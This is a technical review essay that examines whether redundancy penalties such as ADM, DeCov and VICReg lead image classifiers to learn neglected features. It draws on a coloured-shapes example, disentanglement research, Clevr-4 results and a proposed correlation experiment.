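An encoder can have a shape dimension if it gives up the full colour dimension. Suppose one dimension separates squares from triangles. The other is +1 for green triangles and for squares in the left half of the picture, and −1 for blue triangles and for squares in the right half. If squares appear equally often in both halves, the dimensions are independent, and a linear head can still separate all three classes. The dimensions carry 0.918 and 0.667 bits about the class, which add up to the 1.585 bits needed to identify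 it. So the penalty does not rule out shape. But this encoder is more contrived than one that outputs colour and position, and its shape dimension could just as well encode whether the object is red.

### The margin in the earlier version of ADM

De Plaen and colleagues noticed this conflict in the February 2025 version of their paper. They pointed out that a training image shows a green triangle with probability 1/3, but if colour and shape were independent, that probability would be $1/3 \times 2/3 = 2/9$. For classifiers, they therefore added a margin that allows some dependence. The June 2026 version keeps the coloured-shapes example but drops the caveat and the margin. Its classifier loss is the cross-entropy plus the full penalty, which they describe as "encouraging the encoder to capture multiple factors of variation", with shape and colour as the example.

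A margin switches the penalty off once the prediction error exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1. When colour determines shape exactly, the prediction error for a shape dimension is 0, so the penalty on shape stays on if the threshold applies to each dimension separately. With a threshold of 0.8, the encoder could avoid the penalty only by mixing shape with so much noise that colour explains at most a fifth of the dimension's variance.

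A threshold on the average error is more lenient. In an embedding with 512 dimensions, of which two encode colour and shape and the rest are independent, the average error is 510/512, or 0.996, which meets a threshold of 0.9. But an embedding with colour and 511 independent attributes other than shape would also meet it. The threshold can therefore allow the encoder to include shape without a penalty, but it doesn't favour shape over other attributes.

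### Why useful features depend on one another

The same conflict arises whenever one feature is sufficient. Let $A$ be a sufficient feature, $Y$ the label and $B$ any other feature. Since $A$ determines $Y$, whatever $B$ reveals about $Y$ it also reveals about $A$:

$$I(A;B) \;\ge\; I(Y;B).$$

If $B$ is discriminative, the right-hand side is positive, so $B$ depends on the sufficient feature $A$. The proposal is meant for cases in which a network relies on a sufficient feature and ignores another discriminative one. In all of these cases, encoding both features fully violates the independence that the penalty requires.

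Features that are not sufficient often depend on each other too. Suppose there are two classes, with $Y = 1$ with probability $p$ and $Y = 0$ otherwise, and suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent within each class. They might be two imperfect signs of the same disease whose errors are unrelated. Let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the averages of $A$ in the two classes, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ those of $B$. The covariance within each class is zero, so only the differences between the class averages contribute:

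$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = p(1-p)\,(a_1-a_0)\,(b_1-b_0).$$

If the classes are equally common and each sign is a 0 or 1 that agrees with the label 80% of the time, the mean of each sign differs by 0.6 between the classes. The covariance of the two signs is $0.25 \times 0.36 = 0.09$, and their correlation is 0.36. A penalty on covariance therefore discourages encoding both signs, although a doctor would want to check both.

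Two features can be informative even if each has the same average in both classes, for instance if their values are more spread out in one class. Their covariance is then zero, but the identity also holds for any transformations of $A$ and $B$. If the distributions of both features differ between the classes, some pair of transformations has a nonzero covariance, so the features are still dependent. ADM's probes and predictors search for such transformations.

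Embedding dimensions can be independent and still make full use of both features when the label depends on a combination of them. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent with standard normal distributions, and let the label be the sign of $x_1 + x_2$. The sign of either feature alone gives the right label 75% of the time, and the two values together determine it. The covariance identity does not apply here because the features are dependent within each class. In the positive class, for example, a negative $x_1$ requires an $x_2$ large enough to outweigh it, and the correlation between them is about −0.47.

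Examples are simpler with more than two classes. If red squares, red triangles, green squares and green triangles are four equally common classes, colour and shape are independent and a classifier needs both. A redundancy penalty does not discourage learning the second feature in either example. But cross-entropy alone pushes the network to learn both features, because neither is sufficient by itself.

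### What else can fill the dimensions

De Plaen and colleagues describe one problem in which removing redundancy does bring in a neglected factor. They generate observations of three numbers from two independent hidden factors, $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$x = \big(5v_1,\ 3\cos(2\pi v_1/\sqrt3),\ v_2\big).$$

The three numbers have variances of 25, 4.5 and 1, and no pair is correlated. A linear autoencoder compresses each observation into two numbers and reconstructs it from them. When the training removed only linear correlation, the autoencoder kept the two with the largest variance. Both depend on $v_1$, so their distance correlation was about 0.25. With ADM, it kept the first and third numbers, which together represent both hidden factors, and the distance correlation fell to about 0.008.

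This is the proposal's intended effect, but it depends on two conditions that the coloured shapes do not meet. First, the reconstruction loss rewarded any information about the input, so encoding $v_2$ in the freed dimension reduced the loss. A classifier's loss rewards only information that helps to predict the label. Second, $v_2$ was independent of the factor already encoded. Shape is an exact function of colour in the training images, just as the cosine that ADM removed was an exact function of the first number.

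A classifier with a redundancy penalty can fill its dimensions in many ways without using the ignored feature. The most obvious is to encode attributes that are independent of the label, and the Clevr-4 images on which De Plaen and colleagues tested their classifier contain several. An encoder can also spread one attribute over several dimensions. De Plaen and colleagues note that it could write a whole number from 1 to 16 as four binary digits. If all 16 values are equally common, the digits are independent, so the penalty is zero even though the four dimensions describe a single attribute.

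A continuous attribute can fill even more dimensions. If an object's horizontal position is uniform between 0 and 1, its binary digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first digit records which half of the image the object is in, and the second records which half of that half. Later digits correspond to finer and finer stripes, which would be hard for a real network to learn, but a few digits would be enough to fill several dimensions.

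An encoder might also use the noise in each training image to give its dimensions values that look independent on the training set but are meaningless on new images. Measuring the dependence between dimensions on validation images would reveal this if they were no longer independent there, but it would not reveal dimensions that respond to sensor noise, which is just as independent in new images.

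Even when the dimensions carry useful information, they may mix it. If two attributes $u$ and $v$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so are $u$ and the fractional part of $u + v$. If an encoder outputs the second pair, $v$ can still be recovered, but not by a linear readout. De Plaen and colleagues acknowledge that many nonlinear mixtures preserve independence. In self-supervised learning on ImageNet, a linear readout reached 65.3% with ADM, compared with 73.2% for both Barlow Twins and VICReg, even though ADM had much less dependence among its dimensions. They suggest that ADM's features may have been available only to a nonlinear readout. A classifier's linear head has the same limitation.

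### Evidence from correlated factors

This conflict also arises, in a more general form, in research on disentanglement. A disentangled encoder gives each underlying factor of an image, such as an object's size or colour, its own dimension. Many methods try to achieve this by making the dimensions independent, which suits artificial datasets in which every combination of factors is equally common.

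Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to study the effect of correlations between factors in the data. Most were variational autoencoders, whose loss includes a term that pulls the embedding towards a distribution with independent dimensions. In one dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. When this correlation was strong, two dimensions typically each encoded a mixture of size and angle. One tracked size and angle increasing together, and the other tracked deviations from that pattern.

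They measured how hard it was to separate two factors in the embedding. For size and angle, this entanglement score averaged 0.38 when the two were most strongly correlated and 0.08 when they were uncorrelated. The median for pairs of uncorrelated factors stayed at about 0.09. They also proved that a model of this kind cannot match the distribution of correlated data exactly while keeping the factors in separate dimensions, so encouraging independent dimensions pushed the models away from isolating the factors.

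These encoders mixed the factors but did not have to lose information about them. Träuble and colleagues give body height and foot length as an example of correlated factors. An encoder could output a person's height and the difference between their actual foot length and the length their height predicts. A readout could then recover foot length from those two numbers. In the coloured shapes, by contrast, colour predicts shape without error, so there is no such difference to encode.

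Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) proved in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that if two factors share information, and the parts of the embedding assigned to them are independent, at least one part cannot fully encode its factor. The proof does not assume that labels are missing, so the result holds even when every factor is labelled.

They illustrated the drawback with a linear problem in which two factors have a correlation of 0.8 during training and none at test time. The model receives a noisy version of both factors and must estimate each one.

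| Training objective | Variance explained in training | Variance explained at test |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction error, with independent estimates | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction error, with conditionally independent estimates | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Without the constraint, the model improves its estimate of each factor by giving a little weight to the other, which helps only while the factors are correlated. The independence constraint makes the model overcorrect. To estimate the first factor, it multiplies the noisy first factor by 1.07 and subtracts 0.46 times the second. This makes the estimates uncorrelated, but the true factors are correlated, so the estimates are worse even on data like the training data.

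The more strongly two attributes are correlated, the less closely uncorrelated dimensions can match them. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, derived the uncorrelated dimensions that follow a given set of attributes most closely. If an encoder can represent two attributes perfectly and their correlation is 0.8, their formula gives each dimension a correlation of 0.89 with its own attribute and 0.45 with the other. As the correlation between the attributes approaches 1, both figures approach 0.71. Requiring uncorrelated dimensions therefore does limited harm when the attributes are moderately correlated, but when the correlation is nearly perfect, as between redness and squareness, the dimensions barely distinguish the attributes.

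A weaker requirement avoids part of this drawback. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022), the penalty requires only that every combination of values be possible, however rare. Cows usually stand on grass but can also stand on sand, so the encoder can represent animal and background separately without making them independent. Roth and colleagues found that this improved a standard disentanglement score by up to 61% relative to existing methods.

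The coloured shapes fail even this weaker test. Suppose one dimension is 1 for red objects and another is 1 for triangles. The training images produce only the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the penalty also requires (0, 0) and (1, 1). It measures the distance from each missing pair to the nearest existing one, which is 1 here. Replacing the triangle dimension with one for position would again bring the penalty to zero.

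If the data contained even a few red triangles and green squares, all four pairs would exist and the weaker penalty would vanish. ADM's penalty would stay close to 1 if these exceptions were rare. In practice, Roth and colleagues compute their penalty on small batches of images, so the exceptions would have to be common enough to appear in most batches.

### Penalties that condition on the label

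Dependence that comes only from the label disappears among images of the same class, so several methods penalise only the dependence that remains within classes.

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, argue for this using a known bias, such as fur colour in a dataset where the dogs are light and the cats dark. Earlier methods train the encoder until its output is independent of the bias. But a perfect classifier that ignores fur colour would still predict "dog" more often for light animals, because more of them are dogs.

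The proof covers the linear case. Let $S$ be the signal that defines the animal, $L = \zeta S$ the label, and $B = \alpha_1 S + \alpha_2 B^*$ the fur colour, where $B^*$ is independent of $S$. A perfect classifier outputs $\zeta S$. The covariance of this output with fur colour is $\zeta\alpha_1 \mathrm{Var}(S)$, which is nonzero whenever the training data are biased, so penalising the covariance makes the classifier worse. Within one class, a perfect classifier's output is constant, so it is independent of fur colour.

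Funke and colleagues apply the same principle between parts of an embedding. Each part encodes one labelled attribute, and the penalty removes its dependence on the other parts among images that share a value of that attribute. The method works like Brakel and Bengio's discriminator, but shuffles only within each of these groups. In the linear problem above, this conditional penalty recovered the two factors without borrowing or overcorrection.

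They also tested it on face photographs from the CelebA dataset, choosing the training images so that most men smiled and most women did not. An ordinary classifier misclassified 49% of the rare non-smiling men, and the conditional penalty reduced this to 25%. The unconditional penalty seemed to do well when the correlation was reversed at test time, but it did poorly on faces with the same correlation as the training data. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar benefit for agents that learn from images when the correlation between features changes after training.

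These results concern attributes that are correlated but still occur in every combination. In the coloured shapes, colour and shape are both constant within each class. A penalty conditioned on the class therefore measures no dependence between them and does not discourage the encoder from adding a shape dimension. But it also does not penalise redundancy in an encoder that uses only colour, even if all 512 dimensions repeat the same information. After complete neural collapse, every dimension is constant within each class, so the conditional penalty is zero for any such embedding and does not push the encoder to free dimensions for shape.

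When the label is the sign of $x_1 + x_2$, the two features are independent overall but correlated within each class. A conditional penalty, which penalises dependence within each class, therefore discourages encoding both features, while the ordinary penalty on overall dependence does not. Choosing between the two penalties requires knowing how the features relate to the label, which is part of what the designer wanted the network to learn.

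*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) shows that conditioning on coarse labels can also destroy information. In its example, a model has to recognise walking and running from sensor data while ignoring who the person is. Walking includes both strolling and brisk walking, and pace matters because brisk walking resembles running. Some people rarely walk briskly, so pace and identity are correlated among examples labelled "walking", and the penalty makes the encoder lose information about one or the other.

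The coloured shapes would have the same problem if green and blue triangles formed a single class and the green ones were usually smaller. To address this, Hu and Chen look for such subgroups by clustering the embeddings during training, then condition on the clusters. Across seven datasets, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.8% over the best competing method. But their method still requires labels for the attributes the encoder should separate, whereas the original proposal was meant to work with class labels alone.

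### Two encoders with the same training embeddings

No penalty considered so far distinguishes a dimension that detects red objects from one that detects squares on the training images. Suppose two encoders differ in only one dimension, which is 1 for red objects and 0 otherwise in the first encoder, and 1 for squares and 0 otherwise in the second. The two encoders produce identical embeddings for every training image and, with the same head, have the same cross-entropy.

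A redundancy penalty computed from the training embeddings must then be the same for both encoders. This holds for covariance, distance correlation, ADM with ideal auxiliary networks, and any penalty conditioned on the label. More training images of the same three kinds would not help, because the two encoders differ only on combinations such as the red triangle, where one outputs 1 and the other 0. Minimising the loss therefore cannot by itself guarantee that the encoder will use shape, however strong the penalty is.

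This argument concerns only the value of the loss and doesn't cover how training reaches a solution. Two encoders with the same outputs can have different weights and receive different gradients, so the architecture and the optimiser may still make training more likely to reach one than the other. Ordinary training already has such biases, which favoured colour over shape in experiments by Scimeca and colleagues and by Hermann and Lampinen. A redundancy penalty could change training in a helpful way, but only experiments can show whether it does.

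Träuble and colleagues found that models can handle some combinations that never occur in training. They tested an autoencoder that had mixed object size with viewing angle on scenes whose combination of the two had zero probability in the training data. It reconstructed these scenes correctly, and their embeddings extended the regular grid formed by the training embeddings, although nothing in the loss required them to. However, the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct images, and size still varied somewhat among training images with the same angle, so it had evidence about each factor separately. The coloured shapes do not provide such evidence about redness and squareness.

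Other methods avoid the argument by using more than the embeddings of the training images. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) look for interpretable directions in a trained encoder's embedding. They show that independence is enough to find these directions if the underlying concepts are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed. For dependent concepts, they examine how the embedding changes when individual pixels change slightly. One of their assumptions is that each concept affects its own set of pixels, such as those showing a bird's wings or head.

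That kind of evidence can separate redness from squareness. Changing an object's hue slightly should affect a redness dimension, while moving one of its edges should affect a squareness dimension, even if the two dimensions agree on every training image. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) generalise this approach in *Mechanistic Independence*, defining factors by how they act on the image instead of how often their values occur together. But Leemann and colleagues assume that the encoder already represents every concept they want to find, so their method can separate shape from colour but does not make an encoder learn shape.

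Training objectives can also avoid penalising correlation. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a method that recombines parts of the embeddings of different images and requires the results to be valid. The recombined images can include combinations that are rare in the data, which pushes the model to separate the factors. On artificial scenes with up to three pairs of correlated factors, the method's score on a standard disentanglement measure fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80.

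The most direct way to test a redundancy penalty would be to train classifiers on the coloured shapes with and without it, then compare their embeddings of red triangles and red squares. De Plaen and colleagues instead tested their classifier on Clevr-4, where colour, texture and shape vary independently, so encoding all three does not conflict with the penalty.

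## The Clevr-4 experiment: colour and texture in a network trained on shape

*No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) introduced the Clevr-4 images to test whether an algorithm can work out which property a partial set of labels refers to. Each image shows one to ten computer-rendered objects, all with the same shape, texture and colour. Shape, texture, colour and count each have ten possible values, and the shapes include cube, teapot and gear. The generator draws the four attributes independently, so an object's shape gives no information about its colour. Each object also has its own random size, position and pose. The larger version of the dataset has 100,000 images.

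De Plaen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise shape, with and without ADM, for 200 passes through the data. They then froze the encoder and tested all four attributes with a nearest-neighbour readout. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Training on shape labels | Shape | Texture | Colour | Count | Squared distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 100.0% | 25.0% | 16.4% | 36.1% | 0.409 |
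| With ADM, June 2026 version | near 100% | 81.8% | 98.9% | about 36% | 0.038 |
| With ADM and a margin, February 2025 version | 100.0% | 83.7% | 100.0% | 39.6% | 0.067 |

The first row supports the premise that a classifier's embedding is redundant. The other two rows show a very large effect on texture and colour, neither of which helps predict the label.

### How the penalty brings in colour and texture

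Cross-entropy allows the embeddings of all cubes to collapse to a single point, but an embedding that depends only on shape cannot satisfy the penalty. If the ten shapes are equally common, at most two non-constant dimensions can depend on shape alone and still be independent. One could split the shapes into two groups of five, and the other could number the shapes within each group. The embedding has 512 dimensions, so at least 510 have to vary among images of the same shape. Colour and texture are well suited to this because they are independent of shape and visible on every object.

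We can't tell from the nearest-neighbour readout whether the ordinary network had lost colour or only made it less prominent. Vaze and colleagues describe a similar case on the same images. They grouped the images by their embeddings from MAE, a large network trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs. The groups matched colour fairly well but matched shape only 13.5% of the time. After they removed the three directions in which the embeddings varied most, the agreement with shape rose almost sevenfold. The embeddings had therefore contained shape, but other differences between the images had more effect on the distances between embeddings.

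ADM may have worked partly by enlarging traces of colour that a linear readout could already have detected. Hermann and Lampinen found such traces with linear readouts in networks trained on other features. A linear readout of both Clevr-4 networks would show how much of the gain is new information.

The February version gives a single figure for each attribute, without error bars or repeated runs. Its figures for the network without ADM reappear in the June version, so the two comparisons probably share one baseline run. Vaze and colleagues averaged their main Clevr-4 results over five runs. Chance variation is unlikely to produce gains of more than 50 points, but it could easily account for the 3.5-point gain for count.

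The February comparison also has no classifier trained with a covariance penalty, so it cannot show whether removing nonlinear dependence mattered or whether a simpler penalty would have had the same effect.

### Less dependence, but no gain

In the February version, De Plaen and colleagues also tried two other forms of the penalty on the same task. One standardised the dimensions and had no margin. It gave the lowest dependence, a squared distance correlation of 0.009, but accuracy was 21.2% for texture, 16.9% for colour and 22.1% for count. Accuracy was lower than with no penalty for texture and count, and about the same for colour.

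The other form had neither standardisation nor a margin. The encoder raised the prediction error mainly by making its outputs larger. The average length of the embedding vector reached 584, compared with 56 with a margin, and the squared distance correlation was still 0.287. Accuracy was 18.4% for texture and 40.4% for colour.

The standardised run is a problem for the proposal because it reduced redundancy between the embedding dimensions, as the penalty is meant to do, but still didn't produce the features the penalty was expected to encourage. The dimensions may have encoded other things that vary between images, such as the position and pose of each object, which amount to dozens of variables in an image with ten objects.

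Colour may also have been present but hard for the nearest-neighbour readout to detect. Suppose 500 independent dimensions, each normally distributed with variance 1, encode other properties, such as position and pose, and three more encode colour. The 500 dimensions then contribute an average of about 1,000 to the squared distance between two random images, with a standard deviation of about 63, while a difference in colour adds only about 7. An image's nearest neighbours would mostly be images with similar positions and poses, whatever their colour. Shape could remain readable because training with cross-entropy pushes the shapes far apart.

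The June version also has no margin, but its penalty did improve texture and colour. De Plaen and colleagues revised the algorithm between the two versions, for instance by introducing the probe networks, so it is unclear which change explains the different results. Together, the results suggest that the details of the penalty matter at least as much as how much dependence it removes.

The successful February run used a margin of 0.4 on the absolute prediction error. The embedding has 512 dimensions and an average vector length of 56, so a typical value has a size of about 2.5. Requiring an error of 0.4 is therefore lenient, unless the values vary little around their averages. Average accuracy on texture, colour and count rose as the margin increased to 0.4, but larger margins gave poor results. If De Plaen and colleagues used these accuracies to choose the margin, they relied on labels for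 the attributes that the encoder was supposed to learn without labels, which someone with only shape labels could not have done.

### Why count did not improve

The network can count. When Vaze and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on count labels, it reached 96.8% accuracy on new images, only slightly below its results for the other three attributes.

Cropping may make it harder for the network to encode count. De Plaen and colleagues trained on random crops that kept at least 60% of each image, and a crop can cut off some of the objects. When Vaze and colleagues made a similar alteration, blanking out patches of the training images, the accuracy of one category-discovery method on count fell from 65.2% to 46.6%. But that method trained the network to give similar embeddings to different versions of the same image, which directly discourages encoding the number of visible objects. A shape classifier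 has no such term in its loss, so cropping makes the count less consistent but does not penalise the network for encoding it.

A likelier reason is that the penalty doesn't favour count over easier attributes. A network can identify colour or texture from a small part of one object, whereas counting requires it to find every object in the scene. The area the objects cover indicates their number only roughly, because the objects come in three sizes. A readout that always narrowed the count to three equally likely values would be right 33% of the time, close to the 36% that the network achieved without ADM. The encoder can fill its dimensions with the positions and poses of the objects, so the penalty does little to make this rough estimate exact.

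### Why this is not the coloured-shapes problem

Shape was the only one of the four attributes that predicted the label, so the network was not relying on a shortcut when it used shape. The experiment shows that ADM can add attributes unrelated to the label, in this case colour and texture, to an embedding. It gives no direct evidence about features that predict the label but that a classifier ignores.

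The network also did not have to deal with new combinations. The four attributes have 10,000 combinations, so the full dataset contains about ten images of each. Shape and colour alone form 100 pairs, with about 1,000 images each. After a random split into training and validation images, almost no validation image has a combination that is missing from the training images, as the red triangle was.

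The original head had little room to improve either, because it already recognised shape almost perfectly. The gain is in transfer to other tasks. It would help a company that trained a network to sort products by shape and later wanted to sort them by colour, but it does not make the shape classifier more reliable.

### The same penalties without labels

De Plaen and colleagues also trained self-supervised encoders on Clevr-4. The February version compares ADM with VICReg's covariance penalty and with SimCLR, a contrastive method.

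| Method | Shape | Texture | Colour | Count | Squared distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 58.8% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 28.4% | 0.029 |
| VICReg | 93.1% | 89.2% | 99.5% | 27.5% | 0.035 |
| ADM | 93.8% | 88.5% | 100.0% | 30.6% | 0.081 |

VICReg did about as well as ADM, and De Plaen and colleagues conclude that removing linear correlation is enough in this simple setting. This makes it more important that the classifier comparison did not include a covariance penalty, since a method that needs less computation might have produced much of the same gain there. Dependence does not predict accuracy in this table either. SimCLR had the lowest dependence and by far the lowest accuracy on shape and texture, while ADM had the highest dependence.

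Training settings made a larger difference than the choice between VICReg and ADM. In shorter runs without extra layers after the encoder, VICReg's accuracy on shape ranged from 44.4% to 91.4%, depending on the learning rate and batch size. When De Plaen and colleagues applied VICReg's penalty after extra layers, as is normal for the method, accuracy on shape never exceeded 64%. Accuracy on count stayed near 30% or below for all three methods in the table. Cropping is a more plausible cause of this low accuracy, because the loss directly rewards similar embeddings for crops that show different numbers of objects.

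### Independence and ease of readout

On ImageNet, whose photographs are far more varied, lower dependence came with lower accuracy. In the June version, the measured dependence was 0.022 for ADM and 0.128 for Barlow Twins, and a linear readout was about eight points less accurate with ADM.

De Plaen and colleagues' explanation is that a linear readout may miss some of ADM's features. For instance, a linear readout misses $v$ when an encoder outputs $u$ and the fractional part of $u + v$. A nearest-neighbour readout could recover $v$, because images with similar outputs almost always have similar values of $v$.

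A linear readout can therefore pick out three useful dimensions among hundreds, but it misses properties stored only in combinations of dimensions. A nearest-neighbour readout can use those combinations but may do badly when many dimensions are irrelevant. Comparing a linear readout with a small nonlinear one on the same ImageNet embeddings would test De Plaen and colleagues' explanation.

Other explanations are plausible. In the February version, where ADM reached 63.2%, De Plaen and colleagues suggested that strict independence may conflict with the aim of giving two versions of an image similar embeddings. They also noted that real concepts such as cars and roads tend to appear together, so an encoder that represents both cannot keep them independent. Training time probably contributed too, since the February run lasted 100 passes through the data and the Barlow Twins result comes from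 1,000.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary the correlation between colour and shape in training, then evaluate the classifier on images where they conflict. Funke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pairs of partly covered handwritten digits. Each digit was a 3 or an 8, and the network had to identify both. Matching pairs were more common than mixed ones in training, but the researchers varied this correlation in the test images, including cases where mixed pairs were more common. Networks trained with cross-entropy alone performed poorly under this change, as did those with an added penalty on all dependence between the two halves of the embedding. A penalty conditioned on the labels worked much better.

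But their network was trained on labels for both digits, which encouraged it to encode both. ADM is supposed to help when the second feature is unlabelled.

The experiment could use existing Clevr-4 images. Each of the ten shapes would get a partner colour. In a training set with correlation $\rho$, a share $\rho$ of the images would show their shape's partner colour, and the rest would show a colour picked at random from all ten. The dataset has about 10,000 images with partner colours, enough for a training set of 8,000 even when $\rho = 1$. At $\rho = 0.99$, about 72 of the 8,000 images would show a colour other than the partner.

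With one dimension for shape and one for colour, the ideal ADM penalty is $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two attributes. The penalty is 0 when the attributes are independent, 0.25 at $\rho = 0.5$, 0.81 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 1 when they always go together. The experiment could therefore show whether the benefit seen on Clevr-4 shrinks as the penalty on encoding both attributes grows. It should include several correlations between 0.9 and 1, because Hermann and Lampinen found that a feature correlated with the label stayed about equally readable until the correlation was quite high.

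The test images would give each shape the partner colour of a different shape. The experimenters would count how often the original head's answer matches the shape and how often it matches the colour. If the training correlation is below 1, shape is the right answer because only shape fits all the training labels. If the correlation is 1, shape and colour both fit them all, so the designer has to choose which counts as right, but the experimenters could still tell from the answers which attribute the head uses.

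The comparison needs networks trained with cross-entropy alone, with a covariance penalty, and with ADM, each from several random starts. The experimenters should choose the penalty weights using validation images with the same correlation as the training set. Choosing them on conflicting images would use information that someone facing a real shortcut would not have.

Finally, linear and nearest-neighbour readouts, trained on images where shape and colour are independent, would test what each encoder represents. If ADM makes shape easier to read out but the original head still relies on colour, ADM has improved transfer without making the classifier more robust.

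## Covariance penalties on natural images: accuracy and transfer

The Clevr-4 comparison did not include the simplest alternative to ADM, a classifier trained with a covariance penalty. Researchers have trained such classifiers on photographs since 2015, first to improve accuracy on the training task and later to improve transfer.

### DeCov and overfitting

Cogswell and colleagues designed DeCov to reduce overfitting, the gap between a network's accuracy on its training images and on new ones. They had noticed that networks with a smaller gap also had less correlated hidden units, and wanted to know whether lowering the covariance would narrow the gap. They compared DeCov with dropout, the standard remedy at the time.

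| Test accuracy | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 75.2% | 77.5% | 79.7% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 77.4% | 79.9% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 38.5% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.7% | 59.0% | 58.9% | 59.1% |

DeCov beat the unregularised network in every row, by over 4 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.2 on ImageNet. With AlexNet on ImageNet, dropout alone beat DeCov alone by a couple of points at higher image resolutions. Adding DeCov to networks that had already trained with dropout left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower.

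On CIFAR-10, the small network classified all its training images correctly without DeCov and 88.8% of them with it. This suggests that DeCov helps by making the training images harder to memorise, which can improve test accuracy even if the network learns no new feature.

One of their tests, on artificial images, comes closer to the shortcut problem. Each image contained two handwritten digits, and the network had to name both. During training, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, but in the test images the digits were unrelated. DeCov raised accuracy from 96.75% to 97.99% on the right digit and from 97.94% to 98.74% on the left. Cogswell and colleagues had biased the right digit more strongly, and they take its larger gain as a sign that DeCov corrected for the false relation. But DeCov removed 38% of the errors on the right digit and 39% of those on the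 left, so a general reduction in overfitting would explain the result equally well. The network also had labels for both digits, so it had no reason to ignore either.

### Covariance, variance and class labels

Choi and Rhee (2018), in *Utilizing Class Information for Deep Network Representation Shaping*, measured DeCov's effect on a hidden layer. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, DeCov lowered the average covariance between units from 2.08 to 0.01 and the test error from 2.85% to 2.50%. But the units' average activity also fell, from 4.93 to 0.50, which accounts for most of the drop in covariance. Correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, fell only from 0.27 to 0.19.

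DeCov was compared with three related penalties. One penalises the covariance between units across images of the same class, and the other two penalise the variance of each unit, either over all images or within each class.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 61.3% |
| Covariance (DeCov) | 25.0% | 59.9% |
| Covariance within classes | 23.0% | 57.0% |
| Variance | 21.4% | 57.7% |
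| Variance within classes | 21.6% | 56.8% |

Both variance penalties did better than DeCov, although neither targets redundancy. On the handwritten digits, penalising variance within classes gave the lowest error, 2.42%, while the correlation between units rose from 0.27 to 0.36. So better accuracy on the training task does not require lower redundancy. This penalty also pushes the network towards neural collapse, which removes detail that a readout for a new task might need.

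The gains nearly disappeared in a stronger network. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 had an average error of 6.31% without a penalty, 6.26% with DeCov and about 6.2% with each of the other penalties. Choi and Rhee consider the mechanism unclear and suggest that the penalties may just be useful for tuning. *Statistical Characteristics of Deep Representations* (2018) tested twelve regularisers on many classification tasks and similarly found that none of the statistical properties it examined was required for good performance.

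A small gain can also depend on which images are in the training set. Dean and Sarkar (2024), in *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates the Perils of Overfitting*, therefore trained each network on 12 random subsets of the available images. Trained on random halves of CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 averaged 66.1% accuracy without a penalty, 66.7% with DeCov, and 67.2% with their own penalty, which lowers covariance within classes and keeps the class means apart. Removing weight decay had a much larger effect, lowering the unpenalised network's average to 59.4%. In a ResNet-34 with a narrow final layer, trained on 30% of the images, DeCov lowered accuracy from 51.7% to 51.5%.

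### Later penalties on the training task

*WLD-Reg* (Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues, 2023) penalises units in the last hidden layer for producing similar values on the same images. This differs from penalising dependence. If one unit always outputs 5 more than another, the two are perfectly correlated, but WLD-Reg treats them as different. A second term limits the size of the outputs, because otherwise scaling up all the values would reduce the penalty.

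On ImageNet, WLD-Reg lowered a ResNet-50's error from 23.84% to 23.24%, and DeCov lowered it to 23.62%. In a wider ResNet-50, DeCov raised the error from 22.42% to 22.68%, while the best version of WLD-Reg lowered it to 21.75%. That version also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by 2 points. Since test accuracy rose by 0.7 points, about two thirds of the narrowing came from lower training accuracy.

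These penalties helped more when some training labels were wrong. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50's error was 45.1% without a penalty, 41.9% with DeCov and 40.0% with the best version of WLD-Reg. With clean labels, the errors were 33.4%, 32.3% and 32.0%. Memorising wrong labels does more harm than memorising correct ones, so this pattern supports the view that the penalties work mainly by limiting memorisation.

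Covariance penalties can also rescue training that would otherwise fail. *Weak-SIGReg* (Akbar, 2026) takes random combinations of embedding dimensions and pushes their variances towards 1 and their covariances towards 0. On CIFAR-100, this raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 20.7% to 72.0%, but the unpenalised transformer had barely trained. After Akbar tuned the transformer by hand, it reached 70.8% without the penalty and 71.7% with it. A ResNet-18 trained with the usual image distortions scored 82.1% with or without the penalty.

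Akbar also tested a stronger penalty that pushes the embedding dimensions towards being independent and normally distributed. It was more accurate than the covariance penalty on the tuned transformer, at 72.7%, but less accurate on the ResNet-18, at 81.2%. Penalising more than linear dependence therefore did not consistently improve accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues judge that such penalties bring only modest gains on the training task, and most of these results are consistent with that. When they applied a penalty while training networks to recognise actions in videos, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Their gain was larger, from 37.4% to 40.4%, on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the rarest classes had only five training images.

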